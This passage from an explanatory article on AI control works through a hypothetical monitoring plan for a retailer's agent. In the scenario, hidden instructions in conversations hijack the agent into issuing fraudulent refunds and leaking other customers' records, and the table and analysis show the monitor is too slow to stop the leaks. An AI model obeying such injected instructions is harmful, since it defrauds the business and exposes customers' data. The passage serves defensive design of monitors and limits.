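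An operator can also look for signs that a repair is falling behind schedule. For each known fault, it can record when staff found it, how often it has recurred and how many times they have postponed the repair. It should also count attempts that the safeguards blocked, which Mowshowitz says is the addition he would most like to see in OpenAI's guidelines. If safeguards stop 99 attempts out of 100, an operator that counts only successful attempts will see 1% of the problem.

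### A plan for the retailer's agent

Suppose the retailer's agent handles a million conversations a month (all the numbers here are invented). Two thousand contain hidden instructions, and the agent obeys 1% of these, so attackers hijack it 20 times. In 15 cases they want a refund of \$200, and in five they want another customer's address and order history. The retailer puts the harm from each leak at \$5,000, including the harm to the customer. Without monitoring, the expected harm is \$28,000 a month, and the retailer has decided to accept no more than \$5,000.

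| Requirement | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Fault and precursor | The agent obeys hidden instructions. It then requests a refund to an unknown account or opens another customer's record. |
| Coverage | The monitor reads every conversation, and staff compare its count with the supplier's bill each day. |
| Recall | It caught 285 of 300 staged attacks, with misses spread evenly across routes. It raises 500 false alarms a month, or 33 hours of review. |
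| Response time | *Refunds:* at most 35 minutes in 100 surprise drills, compared with a 60-minute hold on payments. *Leaks:* 20 seconds, compared with a lead time of 2 seconds. **Fails.** |
| Stop rule | Software cancels a refund if nobody answers the alert within 30 minutes. The agent stops if the monitor fails, or after 30 confirmed hijackings in a month. |
| Limits on exposure | Refunds to new accounts can't exceed \$200 each or \$2,000 a day. The agent can open any customer's record. |
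| Model changes | The agent stops until staff have repeated the tests. |
| Records | Write-once storage holds every conversation and action. |
| Outside verification | A security firm designs the staged attacks and times the drills. |
| Restart | Staff have found the cause, the security firm has looked for other routes, and the head of security has approved. |
| Expiry | The plan ends after six months. By month three, engineers must have tested a version that obeys at most one attack in 10,000. |

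The plan works for refunds. The tests indicate that the monitor catches at least 92% of fraudulent refunds, and the drills indicate that the response is timely in at least 97% of cases, each with 95% confidence. Every refund request leaves a record, and cancelling a payment does no harm. Monitoring and response together therefore stop about 89% of fraudulent refunds (0.92 × 0.97), which reduces the expected loss from \$3,000 to about \$320 a month.

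The plan fails for leaks because the monitor responds too slowly. The agent sends its reply two seconds after opening a record, but the monitor needs 20 seconds to reach a decision. It therefore prevents none of the five leaks, and raising its recall to 100% would not change that. The total expected harm is about \$25,300 a month, five times the retailer's limit.

The retailer could hold each reply until the monitor has finished. If that works as reliably as the refund process, the expected harm falls to about \$3,000, and the plan passes. The plan would fail again if the monitor's recall fell below about 85% after a model change, or if attacks rose from 2,000 to more than about 3,300 a month. The stop rule uses 30 caught hijackings because the monitor would catch about that many at 3,300 attacks a month.

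Ordinary software could instead limit the agent to the record of the logged-in customer, which would prevent the leaks without making anyone wait. Even without a monitor, the remaining refund fraud would cost \$3,000 a month, which is below the retailer's limit.
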